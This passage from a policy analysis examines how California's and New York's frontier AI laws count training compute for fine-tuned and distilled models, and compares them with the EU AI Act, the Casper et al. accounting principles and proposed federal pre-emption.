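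The own-compute reading would also let a corporate group stay below the threshold by splitting training between subsidiaries. One subsidiary could train the model with 9×10^25 operations and another could add 2×10^25. The law combines the revenue of affiliated companies but has no similar rule for compute. A court might treat the two subsidiaries as jointly training one model, particularly if the parent company had planned both stages, but the text does not require it to.

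For Cursor's Composer 2.5, the two readings would give different answers only if total compute were between 10^26 and about 1.18×10^26 operations. Moonshot's base model accounted for only 15% of the compute, so above that range Cursor's own share would exceed 10^26. For Composer 2, where Cursor supplied about three-quarters of the compute, the upper end would be about 1.33×10^26. Cursor could also argue that a model specialized in programming is not "designed for generality of output" and is therefore not a foundation model.

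Under the inherited-compute reading, a small firm that spends a few hundred dollars fine-tuning a very large model could acquire the same legal status as the lab that spent $100 million on the original run, which is an implausible result. The firm could argue that it adjusted a frontier model and did not "train" one, but that argument is harder to reconcile with a clause that treats fine-tuning as part of a model's training compute.

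Even if the firm became a frontier developer, its duties would be modest. It would have to publish a report before deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, and a lightly fine-tuned model may be neither. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The firm would also have to report serious safety incidents. The act's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers.

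The choice of reading matters more for a large company outside the AI industry. Suppose a bank with $10 billion in revenue fine-tunes an open model that was trained with more than 10^26 operations. On the inherited-compute reading, the bank could become a large frontier developer and need a full framework for catastrophic risks. The working group worried about companies like this. On the own-compute reading, the bank has no duties as a developer unless it uses more than 10^26 operations itself.

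The trade groups asked the legislature to clarify instead that the original developer is not responsible for a model after an unaffiliated company has substantially modified it. They argued that downstream developers routinely fine-tune models in ways that could increase risk. The words "the developer applies" partly address this concern by excluding other companies' training from the original developer's count, but they do not establish who is responsible for a modified copy of a model that was above the threshold before the modification.

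### Distilled models under the California count

The clause does not appear to count a teacher's training toward its student's total. If the student in the earlier example was trained from scratch, it has its own original training run. Its developer did not modify the teacher, so the teacher is not a "preceding foundation model" in the sense the clause requires. The student's total remains 2×10^25.

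The best contrary argument relies on the words "shall include". Because the list is not exhaustive, the count might also cover computing used to produce the student's training data. But that computing would usually add little to the total. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a teacher with one trillion parameters uses about 2×10^23 operations to generate 100 billion tokens. That increases the student's total by 1%. The teacher would have to generate about 40 trillion tokens to bring the student's total up to 10^26 operations.

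Counting the teacher's own training requires a bolder argument, that the student is a modified version of the teacher because it reproduces the teacher's abilities. That is a very broad reading of "modifications." New York's legislature had also passed its distillation clause in June, so California's legislators could have copied it, but they did not. The omission could have other explanations, but it gives a court little reason to read distillation into the text.

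The answer changes if the student starts from existing weights. If a developer makes the student by removing parts of the teacher and retraining what remains, the student is much more plausibly a modification of the teacher, so the teacher's original training run should count. A developer can also fine-tune an unrelated model on the teacher's answers. If that model took 9×10^25 operations to train and the fine-tuning takes 2×10^25, the result passes the threshold because the unrelated model's training counts, regardless of how much compute the teacher used.

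A company that trains the teacher but sells only a student made from scratch is still a frontier developer because of the teacher. If it is large, it must send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using the teacher internally. It does not have to publish a transparency report for the student. The whistleblower rules cover risks from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including a student that is not itself a frontier model. They therefore protect an employee responsible for managing safety risks who reports a catastrophic danger from the student.

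## New York adopts California's count, and distillation drops out (2026)

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would soon rewrite it through a follow-up law, which New York calls a chapter amendment. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the governor signs the bill the legislature passed, and legislative leaders then introduce a second bill with the agreed changes. The second bill for the RAISE Act, A9449 in the Assembly and S8828 in the Senate, repealed the original act's entire text and replaced it with a modified copy of California's SB 53 that omits the original's distillation clause.

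### The negotiation

Hochul's opening offer was California's law almost word for word, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She treated it as her best offer, but the sponsors would not accept it, and the talks stalled for a while. MultiState reports that she had threatened to veto the bill if they did not accept it. Bores blamed her rewrite on pressure from large technology companies, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*.

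The sponsors won back several provisions. Companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days, large developers must describe their safety measures "in detail", and a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees the law. None of these changes affected which models the law covers. The sponsors also wanted to keep compute spending as the test for a large developer, but the final law uses Hochul's revenue test.

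Hochul gave only a general reason for the changes. In her approval message, which Berman and Oberfield (2025) quote in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". This criticism fits the distillation clause, which left its main terms undefined, but the quoted passage does not mention distillation. Neither do the legislative findings in the text of the amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Most likely, nobody singled the clause out. Hochul started from a California text that had no such clause, and the sponsors used their bargaining power on other things.

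### Was the old clause ever in force?

On a literal reading, the original act was in force for eight days. It was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after 19 December 2025, which was 19 March 2026. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026), the Senate passed the amendment by 58 votes to 1 on 28 January, the Assembly passed it on 11 March, and it reached the governor on 20 March. Hochul signed it on 27 March.

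Section 3 of the amendment moved the start of the 2025 act to 1 January 2027, and section 5 made that change effective immediately. The amendment does not backdate the change, so the original act, with its distillation clause, appears to have been in force from 19 to 26 March. The repeal takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the postponed act, so the distillation clause will not come back into force before the new definition replaces it.

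The eight days probably had no practical effect. The planned changes had been public since December, and lawyers were already advising companies based on the agreed version. Eden, for example, told readers on 2 January that the law would take effect in 2027. If a large developer had released a distilled model that week without a safety protocol, the attorney general could have argued that it broke the law, but a court might well have been reluctant to penalize a company for relying on the announced date.

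### What changed

The amended act defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it uses California's wording to count later training. It therefore leaves the same questions open as California's law, including whether a company that modifies someone else's model must itself use more than 10^26 operations before it has any duties.

New York's text helps somewhat with one of these uncertainties, because it defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". If two subsidiaries split the training of one model so that neither used 10^26 operations, the attorney general could argue that together they are a single frontier developer.

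The table compares some models under the two New York texts, assuming that the original act's cost test applied at the prices given.

| Model | Act as signed in December 2025 | Amended act |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained with 9×10^25 operations for $90 million, then trained by the same company with 4×10^25 for $40 million | Covered only if both stages belonged to the "final training run" | Covered |
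| Trained with 1.2×10^26 operations for $60 million, after computing prices halve | Not covered | Covered |
| Student trained for $6 million on the answers of a covered teacher | Covered, if it met the definition of distillation | Not covered unless its own count passes 10^26 |
| Specialized biology model trained with 2×10^26 operations for $200 million | Covered | Probably not covered, because it is not a foundation model |

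The changes in the first two rows are clear improvements. Reinforcement learning now counts toward the threshold, and cheaper computing no longer removes models from the law's coverage. A developer also no longer needs to know what a rival spent on a teacher model. The last row shows a loss. The original act covered any AI model that met its compute and cost tests, not only general-purpose ones. Losing that broader coverage has attracted little attention, but it could matter for a law partly about biological weapons.

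The change in the company test may matter more than the new count or the removal of distillation. Under the original act, a company that had spent more than $100 million training frontier models was a large developer even if it had no revenue. Route Fifty pointed out that this would have covered well-funded startups and Chinese companies, which tend to have lower revenue. Under the amended act, if such a company's revenue is $500 million or less, it has only a frontier developer's lighter duties and, as in California, faces no civil penalties for neglecting them.

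### One definition for two states

eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* quotes Hochul defending the result as a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states. Her argument has some force, because a developer can calculate one total for each model and use it in both states, whereas two definitions would require two sets of records and might give different answers about the same model. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, by the law firm Cooley, concludes that companies could run a single compliance programme, adjusted for New York's shorter deadlines and extra filings.

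When New York copied California's definition, it also copied any mistakes in it and gave up the only provision in either state that dealt directly with distillation. The two definitions may also diverge, because New York's threshold will not change automatically if California's legislature changes its own after the Department of Technology's yearly review.

Law firms' advice to companies that fine-tune models is cautious and not entirely consistent. Cooley warns that later training could push a model over the threshold, and advises any company that fine-tunes, retrains or otherwise materially modifies frontier models to check whether the law applies to it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) tells companies to ask whether their own "current training" exceeds 10^26 operations, which suggests that they need not add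 the original developer's compute. The firm's list of companies that are not frontier developers includes those that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models, but does not mention fine-tuning.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the count as including "any subsequent modifications" to an earlier model. This omits the word "material" and the requirement that "the developer" make the modifications, two of the phrases that would decide a borderline case. Until a regulator or court settles how the count applies, a company that heavily modifies an open model needs both a figure for its own compute and an estimate of the original developer's.

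### Counting the teacher's compute

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) had already proposed a different way to deal with distillation. It argued that a developer should count all the compute it uses to produce a finished model, including the training of any teacher, because developers could otherwise understate a model's cost by leaving out the expensive part. Its example was DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek produced partly by distilling its more powerful R1 model. The widely quoted figure of about $6 million for V3 excludes the cost of training R1.

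Under this rule, the student in the earlier example would total 2.2×10^26 operations, 2×10^26 from its teacher and 2×10^25 of its own, well over the threshold. The rule has several advantages over New York's old clause. It applies regardless of whether the student is smaller than the teacher, how similar their abilities are, or whether the developer used supervised or reinforcement learning. A developer can't avoid the threshold by adding an intermediate model, because the compute for every step counts. The rule can also cover a student whose teacher was below the threshold. For example, a teacher at 9×10^25 operations and a student at 2×10^25 add up to 1.1×10^26.

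It can also cover too much. If a lab uses a very large teacher to train ten small models, including one that runs on a phone, each inherits the teacher's full total. New York's clause at least required similar abilities and a cost above $5 million. Casper and colleagues partly recognize the problem, noting that regulators may prefer to regulate developers or model families to avoid redundant requirements for each model.

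The proposal also does not deal fully with companies that distil a rival's model. It counts compute that a developer incurs through its own activities, purchases and partnerships. A company that buys answers from a rival's chatbot has bought the compute used to generate them, but it has not paid for all of the training of the rival's model. On the most natural reading, that training does not count, so the purchase adds only the small amount of compute used to generate the answers. New York's clause was broader because it covered models distilled from other companies' models.

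The 2024 guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of major AI companies, are narrower. According to Casper and colleagues, they let a developer train a model on a teacher's outputs without counting the teacher's training compute. The current California and New York laws probably give the same result for a student trained from scratch.

#### Open models

Casper and colleagues would exempt the compute used to make models and data that others have already released openly. They argue that records of how open models were made are often unreliable, and that anyone can already obtain those models' abilities without effort. The exemption would not apply to a model that the developer had released within the previous six months, for example. Otherwise, a company could publish a half-finished model, continue training it and count only the compute from the second stage.

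If a company adds 2×10^25 operations of training to another lab's open model that took 9×10^25, Casper and colleagues would count only the 2×10^25, whereas California's and New York's laws probably count the original run as well. For distillation, the exemption would have been narrower than New York's old clause, which covered student models whether the teacher was open or closed.

The exemption makes sense for a small business adapting an open model, but it is harder to defend when a modest amount of training gives a very capable open model a dangerous new skill. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators might want a separate rule for such cases, like the one in SB 1047.

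#### Training done only to reduce risk

Their other exemption is for work that only reduces risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. Neither state has this exemption. Under the shared definition, a developer with a model at 9.9×10^25 operations could pass 10^26 by adding 2×10^24 operations of safety training. Unless a court found the training too small to be "material", the law would impose duties because the developer had made the model safer. That is a bad incentive, though it affects only models very close to the threshold.

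An exemption for safety work would be hard to apply because the same round of training often makes a model both safer and more useful. It would also give developers a reason to describe ordinary improvements as safety work. Casper and colleagues would require an auditable justification for each exclusion, within an itemized account of the model's compute. Neither state requires developers to submit such an account.

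They also proposed separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger regulation. The original RAISE Act covered a model that was not distilled only if it exceeded both thresholds. Its cost test therefore narrowed the law, whereas their proposal used one to catch models that a compute test would miss.

### The European approach

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to these principles. Recital 111 counts compute used for activities meant to improve a model's abilities before release, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. This wording could be read to exclude training that only reduces risk. It also covers the compute used to generate a teacher model's answers, though for most student models that amount is small.

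In 2025, the European Commission's draft guidelines went further and supported counting teacher models used for distillation, according to Casper and colleagues. The EU's lower threshold may matter more in practice. The student in the earlier example, at 2×10^25 operations, already exceeds the EU's limit of 10^25, so counting its teacher's compute would make no difference.

Under the Commission's final guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes the provider of a new model, with its own obligations, if the modification uses more than one-third of the compute that went into the original. A company that added 2×10^25 operations to a model trained with 9×10^25 would be adding 22%, so it would not qualify. Cursor's additional training for Composer 2.5, at more than five times the compute of the base model, would be far above the limit. The one-third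 figure is somewhat arbitrary, but companies can use it to determine whether they count as providers, and California and New York offer no equivalent.

### How much the gap matters

Distillation became a more prominent issue after New York dropped its clause. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of distilling American models on a large scale. The old clause would not have worked well against these companies, though the accusation makes its omission look worse.

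The clause covered a student only if its teacher was trained with more than 10^26 operations. If McCandlish is right that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less, many students of those models would have fallen outside it, however capable they were. The state would also have had to show that each student was smaller than its teacher and had similar abilities. Evidence on similar abilities is thin. The comparisons collected by Pistillo and Villalobos mostly measure how much compute distillation saves rather than how close a student comes to its teacher, and a student that takes far less compute to train can still be much weaker.

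Even if the distillation clause had survived, the new revenue test would have limited its effect. A distiller whose annual revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, was $500 million or less would have owed at most the lighter duties. Imposing even those duties would have required redrafting, because the amended act defines a frontier developer partly by how much compute it has used, and distillation is meant to reduce that amount.

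Dropping distillation matters most for a large American lab that keeps a powerful teacher model private and sells a student model trained from scratch. The original act would have imposed safety duties for that student, while the amended act, like California's, does not even require a transparency report. The loss is narrower than the accusations against Chinese companies might suggest, because neither version covered a capable model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and no large teacher.

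### State rules and federal pre-emption

New York can still clarify the count without new legislation. The amendment lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services adopt regulations "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and consider additional reporting requirements. Cooley notes that California's agency has no similar power. The office could explain when fine-tuning is material, say how to estimate another company's compute, or ask developers for the kind of itemized account that Casper and colleagues recommend. It probably could not restore the distillation clause, because the legislature removed distillation from the statute's definition of a frontier model. From January 2028, the office must publish a yearly report, in which it can recommend changes to the law.

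The federal government could make both states' rules irrelevant. A week before Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considered the New York and California laws possible prime targets.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The draft defined "material modification", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office. Neither California nor New York defines the equivalent phrase in its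 counting clause.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It narrows the override of state law, according to *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements published by Trahan's office. One supporter quoted there, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, still wanted assurance that state laws would not lapse before their federal replacements were ready.

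The bill's "large" tier requires more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes fine-tuning and modification in that spending. This would partly restore the approach New York abandoned, which judged a developer by its investment as well as its revenue. But a company that made only cheap distilled models would still spend less than $1 billion.

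The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The wider dispute was still going on in late November, when the privacy group EPIC argued that no president or federal agency can erase state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported. Unless Congress or a court intervenes, New York's new definition will apply from 1 January 2027.
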